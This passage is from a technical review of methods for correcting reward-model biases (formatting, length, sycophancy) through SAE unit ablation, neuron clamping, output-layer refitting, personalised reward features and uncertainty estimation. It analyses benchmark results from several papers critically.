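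The method did not fix the reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user. The edit could not reduce their preference for a user's wrong suggestions without also reducing their preference for right ones or causing some other loss.

### Switching off sparse autoencoder units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate what the activations mix together more finely. Its encoder converts the activations at a token into a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the active units' fixed vectors, each scaled by how active its unit is. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, as well as the number of active units or the size of their values. Many of the units respond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

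Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, uses published sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B. Each autoencoder converts 4,096 activations into 131,072 units. SteerRM does not update any weights.

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes a question and an answer in Markdown, then removes the Markdown symbols without changing the wording. The researchers discarded near-duplicate questions and faulty pairs, and kept 500 pairs divided equally between code, mathematics, reasoning and chat.
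2. The reward model processes both versions of each answer. The SAEs convert its activations into units, and the procedure averages each unit's activity over the tokens of the text.
3. For each unit, the procedure calculates the mean difference between the Markdown and plain versions (strength) and how much this difference varies between pairs (stability). It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and computes the score mean / (variation + ε), where ε is a small constant.
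4. It selects the ten highest-scoring units across all the layers searched, considering only units that are more active with Markdown.
5. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the SAE encodes the activations, the procedure sets the selected units to zero, and the decoder's output replaces the original activations.

The score is higher for units that respond to Markdown consistently. A unit with a mean of 0.8 and a variation of 0.2 scores about 4, while one with a mean of 0.9 and a variation of 0.6 scores about 1.5. If ε is negligible, however, a unit with a mean of only 0.01 and a variation of 0.001 scores 10, more than either. Developers who reuse the formula should therefore check that the selected units respond strongly as well as consistently.

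Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Even with no unit set to zero, rebuilding the activations in one of the first ten layers moved the reward score by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. These shifts partly cancel when two responses move in the same direction, but they are large compared with the margin of 0.18 in the Schrödinger's cat example, which came from a related model. Subtracting only the selected units' vectors from the original activations would avoid this loss. Developers who follow the published procedure should first measure accuracy with the activations rebuilt and no units removed, to separate the effect of the SAE from that of the edit.

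Sun and colleagues searched and edited only layers 0 to 9 of the network's 32. Beyond layer 9, the error in the rebuilt activations grew by orders of magnitude, and both the number of active units and the shift in the score became erratic. They think reward training had changed the later layers, so that SAEs trained on the original language model no longer fitted them. However, they also report that error and sparsity on the reward model closely matched those on the original model. If this holds for the later layers too, the SAEs already fitted those layers poorly before reward training, and reward training is not the main cause. Training an SAE on the reward model's own activations would help settle the question.

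The table gives SteerRM's effect on RM-Bench accuracy, in points.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 | −0.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +0.7 |
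| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Average | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.5 |

Hard accuracy rose for all six models, but overall accuracy changed by only about half a point on average and fell for two of them. Accuracy on safety prompts fell for all six, by 0.8 points on average.

The result depends on having enough pairs. Sun and colleagues repeated the selection on the Skywork model with different numbers of them.

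| Pairs | Selected units shared with the 500-pair run | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | −8.1 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| 100 | 6 of 10 | −0.9 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 500 | 10 of 10 | −5.0 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | −4.7 | +6.8 | +0.5 |

The researchers describe the results as comparable from 100 pairs upwards, but with 100 pairs the gain on Hard was less than a sixth of the gain with 500. Going from 500 to 1,000 pairs replaced a single unit and lowered the gain by 2.4 points, so individual units matter a good deal. When the researchers varied the number of units removed between 5 and 50, overall accuracy was highest at 30 units, at about 72.1%, and accuracy on the three splits drew closer together as they removed more.

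### Whether a loss on Easy pairs is a cost

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on Easy pairs to the removal of a shortcut, since a model can get these pairs right just by preferring the more elaborate answer.

Normal pairs can be used to check this. Both answers have the same style, so a style bonus largely cancels and accuracy depends mostly on how well the model judges content. A model with no style preference should therefore score about the same on all three splits. Before the edit, the six models averaged 88.1% on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard. If an edit removed the style preference completely and did no other damage, accuracy would fall by 14 points on Easy, rise by 28 on Hard, and rise by nearly 5 overall. The gain on Hard would be larger than the loss on Easy because these models judge content correctly more often than not, so the style bonus overturns more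 correct judgments on Hard pairs than it corrects wrong ones on Easy pairs.

By this standard, if Easy accuracy falls to the Normal level, the model loses only accuracy that did not come from judging content. SteerRM moved Easy accuracy about a third of the way to that level and Hard accuracy about a quarter of the way.

Most of the change in accuracy must come from a weaker style preference rather than random damage to the scores. Random damage could also lower Easy accuracy and raise Hard accuracy, because it pulls every accuracy towards 50%, and Hard started below that. But replacing enough of the models' judgments with coin flips to lower Easy accuracy by 5.1 points would have lowered Normal by 3.2 points and raised Hard by only 0.5. Normal actually fell by 1.0 point and Hard rose by 7.3.

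The loss on Normal pairs is small, but it occurred in all six models, and it is harder to justify because style gives no advantage on those pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, the losses on Easy and Normal pairs together exceeded the gain on Hard pairs.

SteerRM could not have closed the whole gap between the splits, because Markdown accounts for only part of it. In RM-Bench as Liu and colleagues built it, one of the three kinds of Easy pair compares a detailed plain-text answer with a concise one, and neither contains Markdown. SteerRM chose its units from answers with identical wording, so it had little chance of finding units that respond to length.

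RM-Bench also cannot show what users might lose, because one answer in each pair is wrong. It doesn't test whether a reader would prefer the better formatted of two correct answers. Headings help people find their way through long instructions, and code blocks keep indentation intact. A similar loss occurred in earlier experiments, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, in which two training methods made scores less dependent on length. Overall accuracy fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer. Developers who remove format units should therefore also test pairs of correct answers in which people preferred the formatted one.

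### Holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead of SAE units. Their method, causal intervention for reward models (CIRM), targets five attributes that a program can compute: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt (overlap).

1. The reward model processes 500 examples from RewardBench, and the method records every neuron's activation at the last token. A neuron here is one output of a weight matrix inside a layer. FsfairX has about 2.2 million of them.
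2. For each attribute, the method computes the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the attribute in the response.
3. It selects the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest, which are the most strongly negative.
4. It calculates each selected neuron's median activation over the examples.
5. When the reward model scores a new response, the method holds all the selected neurons at their medians.

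Shinoda and colleagues describe the edit in the language of causal inference. They treat the selected neurons m as a mediator, through which features such as length affect the score. For a prompt with two responses, where x1 and x2 each stand for the prompt together with one response, the ordinary margin is the total effect:

r(x1, m(x1)) − r(x2, m(x2))

Holding the neurons at fixed values m* gives the controlled direct effect, which is the margin that remains when the mediator is the same for both responses:

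r(x1, m*) − r(x2, m*)

Suppose a reward model computes its score as content + 0.5m, where m is the activation of a neuron that tracks length. Response A has a content value of 1.0 and an m of 3, so it scores 2.5. Response B has better content (1.6) but an m of 1, so it scores 2.1. Fixing m at its median of 2 changes the scores to 2.0 for A and 2.6 for B, so B now ranks higher.

The direct effect is free of length only if the selected neurons carry all of length's influence on the score. Suppose the score also includes 0.4n, where n is a neuron that has the same activations as m but that the method does not select. After the edit, A scores 3.2 and B scores 3.0, so length still decides the comparison. The edit can also remove too much, because a neuron that correlates with length may also respond to how complete an explanation is, and holding it constant removes both influences.

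In the main example, the prompt is a question about why leaves change color in autumn. Response A is long, has bold text and an opening exclamation mark, and claims that trees release a special "autumn hormone". Response B correctly explains, in two plain sentences, that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible.

| FsfairX | Response A (wrong) | Response B (correct) | Lead of B | Probability that B is preferred |
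|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | −3.0312 | −3.0468 | −0.0156 | 0.496 |
| With CIRM | −3.1250 | −3.0625 | +0.0625 | 0.516 |

Both scores fell, but A's fell six times as much, which reversed their order. But the margins are tiny. All four scores are multiples of 1/64, up to rounding. That is the spacing between neighbouring numbers of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run. If the model ran in this format, A's original lead was the smallest possible difference between two scores of this size, and almost any disturbance could have reversed it.

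The benchmark results are also small. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller reward model, GRM-gemma2-2B, and for FsfairX.

| Test | GRM | GRM with CIRM | FsfairX | FsfairX with CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 88.96 | 89.13 | 86.68 | 86.80 |
| Better response is longer | 89.94 | 90.17 | 95.14 | 95.25 |
| Better response is shorter | 89.34 | 89.42 | 77.93 | 78.02 |
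| Better response has more paragraphs | 92.79 | 93.69 | 93.24 | 93.69 |
| Better response has fewer paragraphs | 90.68 | 89.61 | 75.63 | 74.91 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 86.68 | 86.18 | 88.43 | 88.95 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 71.47 | 71.87 | 75.74 | 75.74 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 45.68 | 47.59 | 49.82 | 49.04 |
| RM-Bench overall | 67.95 | 68.55 | 71.33 | 71.24 |

The overall gains amount to three or four of the about 2,500 pairs in the RewardBench test set. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of the length corrections, but for FsfairX it does so largely by changing very little. FsfairX was 17 points more accurate when the better response was longer, both with and without CIRM.

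CIRM sometimes strengthened a bias. For both models, accuracy fell on pairs where the better response has fewer paragraphs and rose on pairs where it has more. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different attributes interfere with one another. FsfairX also gained half a point on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and lost 0.8 on its Hard pairs, which suggests a slightly stronger preference for elaborate answers. GRM had the best result: it gained 1.9 points on Hard and lost 0.5 on Easy.

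Tuning may explain the difference between the two models. Shinoda and colleagues chose k separately for each attribute from seven values between 50 and 5,000, which allows 16,807 combinations. An automatic search tried 100 of them on the same 500 RewardBench examples that supplied the correlations and medians. It selected 21,500 neurons for GRM (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 for FsfairX (0.085%). The researchers think better tuning might improve the result for FsfairX.

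A search like this can also fit chance features of its data. One pair among 500 changes accuracy by 0.2 points, more than either model gained on the rest of RewardBench. The benchmark is also poorly suited to tuning for some attributes. On test pairs in which the better response has less bold text, every method scored either 66.67% or 100%, so there may have been only three such pairs, and the 500 tuning examples probably contained hardly any. Developers should tune CIRM on responses in which the attributes vary widely, and choose the k that most narrows the accuracy gap between opposite kinds of pair, as long as overall accuracy holds up.

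### Where the network encodes format

SteerRM and CIRM both locate format features in the early layers. When Sun and colleagues listed the 100 SAE units that responded best to Markdown, most were in layers 1 to 3. The result was similar in all six reward models, although some were trained from the base version of Llama and others from the instruction-tuned version. Early layers mostly process individual tokens and local patterns, and Markdown consists of such patterns.

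The text that activates these units supports this reading. One unit in layer 0 responds to any double asterisk, whatever its purpose. Another, in layer 1, responds to headings and code blocks, mainly in software documentation, and one in layer 3 responds to the symbols that separate comments in program code. Because these units are also active on ordinary technical text, switching them off may remove some information about code as well as about formatting.

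Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer, and the neurons most strongly correlated with most attributes were again in early layers. The exception was overlap with the prompt in FsfairX, perhaps because its training data included summaries, which repeat words from the prompt. Neurons that tracked length were mostly in the query projections, which determine what a token attends to. The researchers consider this reasonable because information from the rest of the response can reach the last token only through attention. For the other attributes, many of the neurons were in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes one token at a time.

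These findings show where format first becomes detectable, but later layers also carry information about it. Sun and colleagues searched only up to layer 9, so they could not have found format units beyond it. *One Bias After Another* reduced length bias with a projection at the final layer, so the final features must have carried some information about length. The advantage of an early edit is that format has not yet mixed with judgments about content. A final-layer edit is simpler because developers can build it into the output weights and run the model without changing its code.

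### What each procedure needs

All these edits require access to the reward model's weights, but they differ in what else they need.

| Procedure | Data | Preference labels | SAE | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, as a projection | Pairs that differ only in the attribute | Only to choose the strength | No | An attribute that someone can add or remove by rewriting |
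| SteerRM | About 500 such pairs | None | Yes, one for each edited layer | An attribute that someone can add or remove by rewriting |
| CIRM | About 500 ordinary responses or pairs | Yes, to choose k | No | An attribute that a program can count |

The most restrictive requirement is an SAE, because published ones exist only for some language models. Sun and colleagues call sparse decomposition a prerequisite for effective debiasing, but Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains on Hard pairs without it in *HARVE*. They collected pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed legal or policy answer to a good one of about the same length. For each of three or four kinds of flaw, they averaged the difference in final features between the two answers, then removed the resulting directions from the output weights. This raised Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench's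 Hard pairs from 54.7% to 61.2%.

Those percentages give every prompt equal weight. The official scoring, described in *Patterning in Practice*, gives equal weight to the four domains of chat, code, mathematics and safety. By that scoring, recalculated from the published domain results, HARVE raised accuracy from about 49.0% to 58.4%. This 9.4-point gain is close to the 9.2 points that SteerRM gained on a model of the same name. However, HARVE was tested only on the Hard split of RM-Bench, so the results do not show whether it lost more accuracy than SteerRM on Easy and Normal pairs.

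An SAE can also help identify an attribute without providing the best direction for removing it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) trained an SAE-like network on differences between final features, with one unit assigned to each of several named attributes. Removing the component of the output weights along a unit's decoder vector raised RM-Bench Hard accuracy by an average of 0.5 points over five reward models. Removing the component along the covariance between the features and the unit's activity raised it by an average of 6.2 points.

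A short calculation suggests why. The covariance between the score and the attribute is

Cov(w · h, z) = w · C

Removing the component of w along C makes this product zero, so the new score no longer rises or falls linearly with the attribute. Removing the component along the decoder vector may not do this, because other features that vary with the attribute still affect the score. Like the regression on length, removing the component along C also removes some of the score's dependence on quality if good answers tend to have more of the attribute. BiasReducer therefore limits the strength of each edit according to how much it reduces accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

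None of these methods can find a bias that nobody has named. BiasReducer comes closest, because it prepares edits for a list of attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and chooses among them for each new dataset. It ranks the edits by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores, which requires responses but no labels. With 100 examples from each part of a dataset, it made the same choice as with all the examples in 89% of trials. An attribute missing from the list can still distort the scores, and correcting for another attribute may give it more influence. Lamparth and colleagues think sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to gain influence when developers correct for length.

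## Fitting small components to frozen features and estimating uncertainty

Editing a reward model's activations corrects only biases that someone has identified. Developers who have preference labels can instead use them to fit a new output layer to the frozen features. The same calculation estimates how uncertain each score is, which helps keep a policy away from responses unlike any in the labelled data.

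### Refitting the output layer

A refit replaces the output weights w with new weights v and leaves the backbone as it is.

1. Collect preference pairs that the reward model did not train on, and divide them into three sets for fitting, tuning and testing.
2. Run the backbone once on every response and save the features.
3. For each pair, subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one to get a difference vector Δ.
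4. Find the v that minimises the following sum over the fitting pairs:

Σ log(1 + exp(−v · Δ)) + (λ / 2) · |v − w|²

5. Repeat step 4 for several values of λ, keep the one with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the tuning pairs, and measure accuracy on the test pairs.

The sum over pairs is the Bradley-Terry loss. The term with λ is a regulariser that penalises departure from the old weights. The full objective is a form of logistic regression with a single minimum, so ordinary software finds it quickly.

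Many published fits pull the weights towards zero by penalising |v|² instead of |v − w|². *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, does this for its linear head. Zero is a reasonable default for a backbone that has no output layer yet. But a faulty reward model usually ranks most pairs correctly, so its old weights are a better default when there are few labels.

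A refit can correct the weighting of qualities that the features encode, but it cannot add a distinction that the features lack. Suppose the features encode correctness and warmth, with old weights of 1 and 2. A correct but cold answer leads a warm but wrong one by 1 in correctness and trails it by 0.8 in warmth. Its margin is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. With new weights of 2 and 1, the margin is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the correct answer ranks first. The warmer of two equally correct answers still scores higher, which would not happen if developers had removed the warmth direction from the features.

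The method comes from image and text classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied classifiers that had learned shortcuts, such as telling waterbirds from land birds by the background of the photograph. They froze each network and refitted its last layer on a small dataset in which the background no longer predicted the class. The refitted classifiers relied much less on the background, so the features must already have encoded the birds themselves. In reward modelling, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the output layer while the policy trains.

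### Balancing the fitting data

A refit on ordinary preference data can learn the old bias again. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 700 of 1,000 pairs. An output layer that used only length, adding a bonus a to the longer response, would have an average loss of

0.7 · log(1 + exp(−a)) + 0.3 · log(1 + exp(a))

The loss is lowest at a = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so the fitted bonus favors longer responses. Developers can balance the data by giving each of the 700 pairs a weight of 0.71 and each of the other 300 a weight of 1.67. The two groups then have equal total weight, so the best bonus is zero.

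Reweighting can also overcorrect. Suppose people don't care about length, and the longer response won the 700 pairs only because longer answers in these data tend to be more complete. The weights multiply the odds that the longer response wins by 3/7 in every pair, regardless of the responses' content. If the features encode length, the refit will learn a penalty of about 0.85 for the longer response, although there was no bias to remove. Like the regression on length, reweighting treats the whole association between length and preference as an error.

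Constructing the pairs is a safer way to balance the data. Developers can ask a language model to write a short and a long version of each answer in a pair, keeping that answer's content the same, and fit to all four combinations. The better answer is then longer in one combination, shorter in another and about equally long in the other two. Length predicts neither the label nor the quality of the content, so rewarding or penalising it does not improve the fit. This approach also works better for several attributes at once. With three attributes there are eight groups of pairs to balance, and in ordinary data the rarest group may contain only a handful of pairs.

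### Too many weights for the labels

A new output layer has enough weights to fit a few hundred pairs perfectly without learning anything that generalises to new pairs. Without regularisation, the loss then has no minimum. Once every fitting pair is in the right order, doubling the weights v doubles every margin and lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing during training.

With the penalty on |v − w|², the change in the weights is a weighted sum of the difference vectors in the fitting data. Fitting to 300 pairs can therefore change the weights in at most 300 directions and leaves them the same in all others. This limits overfitting, but noise in the labels can still distort the weights in those 300 directions. It is a sign of overfitting if accuracy on the fitting pairs is close to 100% but the new layer does no better than the old one on the test pairs. A larger λ helps, as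 does first reducing the features to the few dozen directions in which responses vary most.

The evidence on how many labels are enough leaves a large gap. *RewardUQ* fits its linear heads to between 62,000 and 273,000 pairs, and these heads are among the best methods it compares. In an experiment on personal preferences, refitting the output layer with ten labels brought no improvement.

### A set of weights for each person

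Raj's method, PEBS, fits a separate map to each rater's scores, but as long as the slopes are positive it predicts the same favourite response for everyone. Giving each person a separate set of output weights removes that restriction. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model the reward for person h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

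where φ is a short list of learned features that everyone shares, and w_h contains the weight that this person gives to each. If one person likes blunt answers and another dislikes them, a single feature for bluntness can serve both, with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

Training jointly fits the backbone, the features and all the raters' weights to ordinary preference pairs, each labeled with an anonymous rater ID. To adapt the model to a new person, developers freeze the features and use logistic regression to fit only that person's weights, w_h, to their choices.

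Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to collect the training data. With m raters who label n pairs each, the gap between the loss in training and the loss on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

where V_within is the variance of the loss among one person's pairs and V_between is the variance of the average loss between people. More labels per rater reduce only the first variance. If V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01, collecting 10,000 labels from 100 people leaves a gap about 4.6 times as large as collecting one label from each of 10,000 people.

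The experiments used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, and the prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each synthetic rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties that a program can measure, such as length or the number of adverbs, and chose the response with the higher total score. The researchers tested the adapted model on 500 new synthetic raters.

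With ten choices per person and 32 learned features, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of the new people's preferences. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten choices did not improve its predictions. Small neural networks on frozen features did poorly, and two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, performed at chance with the ten choices in the prompt. Thirty choices were enough for the reward-feature model to adapt well, and more helped only slightly. In best-of-n with up to 40 responses, its selections were better than those of the ordinary reward model, and the difference grew with n.

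Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters cannot capture how people differ. But the models they compared differed in the number of weights to fit as well as in how their features were learned. The last layer of Gemma 2B has about 2,000 weights, far more than ten choices can determine, while the reward-feature model had 32. The ordinary features may therefore contain more information about individual tastes than this result suggests. To find out which difference mattered, they could have reduced the ordinary model's features to 32 directions before refitting, or used several thousand choices.

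Synthetic raters also suit the method unusually well, because their preferences are exact weighted sums of a few features. A more realistic test used eight or ten existing reward models trained on human preferences as the raters, holding out one at a time. With 50 choices for adaptation, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the unadapted model and the refitted last layer in most cases. The researchers had kept only examples on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

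### Adapting from examples without any fitting

A reward model can also adapt to a person without fitting any weights, if it takes some of that person's choices as part of its input. This is a form of in-context learning. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied it first in a very simple Transformer with one linear attention layer. (They are not the groups behind order consistency and SteerRM.) The layer reads N example choices, each with a feature difference d and a label z of +1 or −1, and predicts the margin of a new pair as

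((z1·d1 + … + zN·dN) / N) · U · d_new

The bracket is a summary of the person, and U is a matrix that training has fixed for everyone. But the summary is not proportional to the person's true weights. Suppose there is one feature and d is always 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the summary of someone with a true weight θ approaches tanh(θ / 2) as examples accumulate, which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.91 for θ = 3. A value of U that is right for the first person gives the second an estimated weight of 1.96 instead of 3, and a preference probability of 0.88 instead of 0.95.

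Sun and colleagues prove that such errors can remain even with unlimited examples, and conclude that correct adaptation from choices alone is impossible, even for expressive Transformers. The proof covers only a linear layer with a fixed U. Logistic regression on the same choices would recover the true weights as examples accumulate, if the examples vary in every feature, because the size of the margin can be inferred from how often each option is chosen. A deeper Transformer might learn to do something similar.

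Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since easy choices tend to be quick. They assume a standard model of decisions in which evidence drifts towards one option at a rate equal to the margin, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. Under this model

margin = ½ · (average label) / (average response time)

The averages are 0.462 and 0.231 for a margin of 1, and 0.905 and 0.151 for a margin of 3. The formula recovers the right margin from them in both cases. The averages must come from several people with the same preferences judging the same pair.

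The table shows accuracy on people whose preferences differed from those in training. The food data come from 42 participants who chose between pairs of snacks. GPT-2 is an early language model with 124 million parameters.

| Test | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic people, linear attention | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Synthetic people, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, 4 examples, GPT-2 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
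| Food, 8 examples, GPT-2 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food, 16 examples, GPT-2 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The synthetic response times came from the same decision model that the method assumes. For synthetic people like those in training, adding response times lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% with linear attention and from 92.5% to 90.5% with GPT-2. In the food test, the features were each participant's own ratings of the snacks, so the model already had most of the information about individual taste. Neither test involved text written by a language model. When a person compares two long responses, the time they take would depend largely on the length of the text, so developers would have to correct for that first.

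*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) applies the in-context approach to reward models for language. Its training objective treats the probability that one response is preferred as unknown, and the model infers it from the example preferences in its input.

With both approaches, adapting to a new person takes little work because the base model has already been trained on choices from many people, with each rater's choices kept separate. A developer with an ordinary frozen reward model can't use either approach without retraining it.

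### How uncertain a linear head is

The refitted weights v̂ are only an estimate, and the loss around its minimum shows how precise it is. Where the loss rises steeply, the labels rule out other values of the weights, and where it is nearly flat they don't. Near the minimum, the loss is approximately

L(v) ≈ L(v̂) + ½ (v − v̂)ᵀ A (v − v̂)

with A = Σ p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ + λI

where p is the predicted probability for each pair and I is the identity matrix. A Bayesian reads the regularisation as a prior belief about the weights, in which case the probability of any v given the labels is proportional to exp(−L(v)). With the approximation above, this is a normal distribution with mean v̂ and covariance A⁻¹. The score v · h is a weighted sum of the entries of v, so its variance is

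hᵀ A⁻¹ h

Papers that write φ for the features give this as φᵀA⁻¹φ. The variance is small if the fitting pairs often differed in the directions that h uses, and large if they rarely did. A cautious developer subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from each score:

penalised score = v̂ · h − k · √(hᵀ A⁻¹ h)

Suppose two features each have a weight of 1. The fitting data contain 400 pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature and 16 pairs that differ by 1 in the second, all with p close to 0.5. If we ignore λ, the diagonal entries of A are 400 × 0.25 = 100 and 16 × 0.25 = 4, and the off-diagonal entries are zero.

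| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 1.6) |
| Score | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Variance | 4/100 + 0.04/4 = 0.05 | 1/100 + 2.56/4 = 0.65 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Penalised score, k = 1 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

B has the higher score, but most of it comes from the feature with little data, so any k above 0.69 puts A first. B still has a 71% chance of being the better response, because its margin is 0.4 and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.71. The penalty makes sense when a policy searches many responses for high scores, because the search tends to find those that the model overrates, often in regions where labels are scarce.

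Responses to the same prompt share much of their feature vector, and the shared part cancels in every Δ, so no amount of preference data reduces the uncertainty about its weight. If the shared part adds 25 to both variances in the example, the standard deviations become 5.00 and 5.06, so the penalties are almost equal and B ranks first again. Developers can avoid this by subtracting the average features of all the responses to a prompt before calculating the variance.

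An uncertainty penalty protects against scores based on too little evidence, but it does little against a bias that the labels support. If the labels favor longer answers across thousands of fitting pairs, the weight on length is estimated precisely and the scores of long answers have low variance, so the penalty on them is small.

### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares the linear head with three other designs in which the uncertainty is the spread between several scores for the same response.

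| Design | What training updates | Source of the several scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | One output layer | None; uses the variance formula |
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on the same features | One score from each network |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of low-rank weights, each with an output layer | One score from each set |
| DPO with dropout | A policy, whose implicit reward supplies the score | 20 runs, each with random features switched off |

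The linear head and the ensemble of heads both keep the backbone frozen, so they count as post-hoc corrections. The researchers trained each design on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. The backbones were general Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

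The linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The backbone mattered more than the design. Both frozen designs did much better on the Skywork reward models than on the general language models, where they did worse than the designs that update the backbone. This is encouraging for anyone with an existing reward model, since its features are already adapted to preferences.

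All four designs were similarly well calibrated on two general backbones with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, with an expected calibration error below 0.1. The researchers also checked whether observed preference rates violated the upper and lower bounds that each design predicted. The average violation was below 0.01 on these backbones and usually below 0.04 elsewhere, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter backbone. Wide bounds are seldom violated, so a low average violation doesn't show that the bounds are informative.

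The ranking of designs depends on a score that the researchers devised. A prediction counts as confident if the score intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With T for the share of pairs in the right order, F for the share in the wrong order, and C_T and C_F for the shares that are also confident, the score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

This score rewards accuracy at least as much as good estimates of uncertainty. A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.46. A model with 90% accuracy that has no uncertainty estimate, and so is confident about every pair, scores 0.62. Part of the advantage of the Skywork backbones therefore comes from ranking more pairs correctly.

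The linear head's variance is also worth checking before reuse. To save computation, the researchers leave out the factor p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Where the data outweigh the regularisation, the full formula would give standard deviations at least twice as large. The published fit also averages the loss over the pairs while the variance formula sums over them, so the same λ has a different strength in each. The researchers did not optimise a policy against any of these reward models, so the results don't show whether better uncertainty estimates reduce overoptimisation.

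### Averaging several frozen models

Developers with several reward models can estimate uncertainty from how much the models disagree, without fitting anything. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and co-authors combined models by taking the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance between members. The last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n and in PPO.

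*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles only partly prevented policies from exploiting reward model errors. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

The reason is visible in the formula for the error of an average. If each of N models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

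σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of its original value and averaging twenty reduces it to 52.5%, but no number of models brings it below 50%. Disagreement between the models measures only the part of the variance they don't share, (1 − ρ)σ².

Suppose three reward models overrate a long, wrong answer by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Averaging their scores leaves an error of 0.6, and taking the lowest score leaves an error of 0.5. The standard deviation between the models is 0.1, so subtracting one standard deviation from the average (k = 1) also leaves an error of 0.5. The models agree because they learned the same bias from similar data, and their agreement makes the score look reliable.

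An ensemble of small heads on one backbone needs the least compute, since the backbone runs only once, but its members are also the most alike. Each head gives the same score to two responses with the same features, so the heads cannot disagree about which is better. An ensemble gains more from models with opposite biases. On RM-Bench, FsfairX gives higher scores to elaborate answers and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct gives higher scores to plain ones, so averaging their scores after putting them on the same scale might cancel part of both biases.

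Arbitrary constants in the scores can also look like disagreement. If one head scores every response to a prompt 3 points higher than the others do, the spread is large even though all the heads rank the responses identically. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with an extra loss term that keeps scores close to zero. For frozen models, developers can instead subtract each model's average score for the prompt from its individual scores.

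### Choosing one model for each comparison

Running every reward model on every response multiplies the compute required, and a vote can overrule the one model that is good at a particular task. Routing instead selects one model for each comparison. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) introduces BayesianRouter, which chooses among four small frozen reward models to label pairs for DPO while the policy trains.

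1. Before policy training, all four reward models judge 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, and the researchers record which models are right on each.
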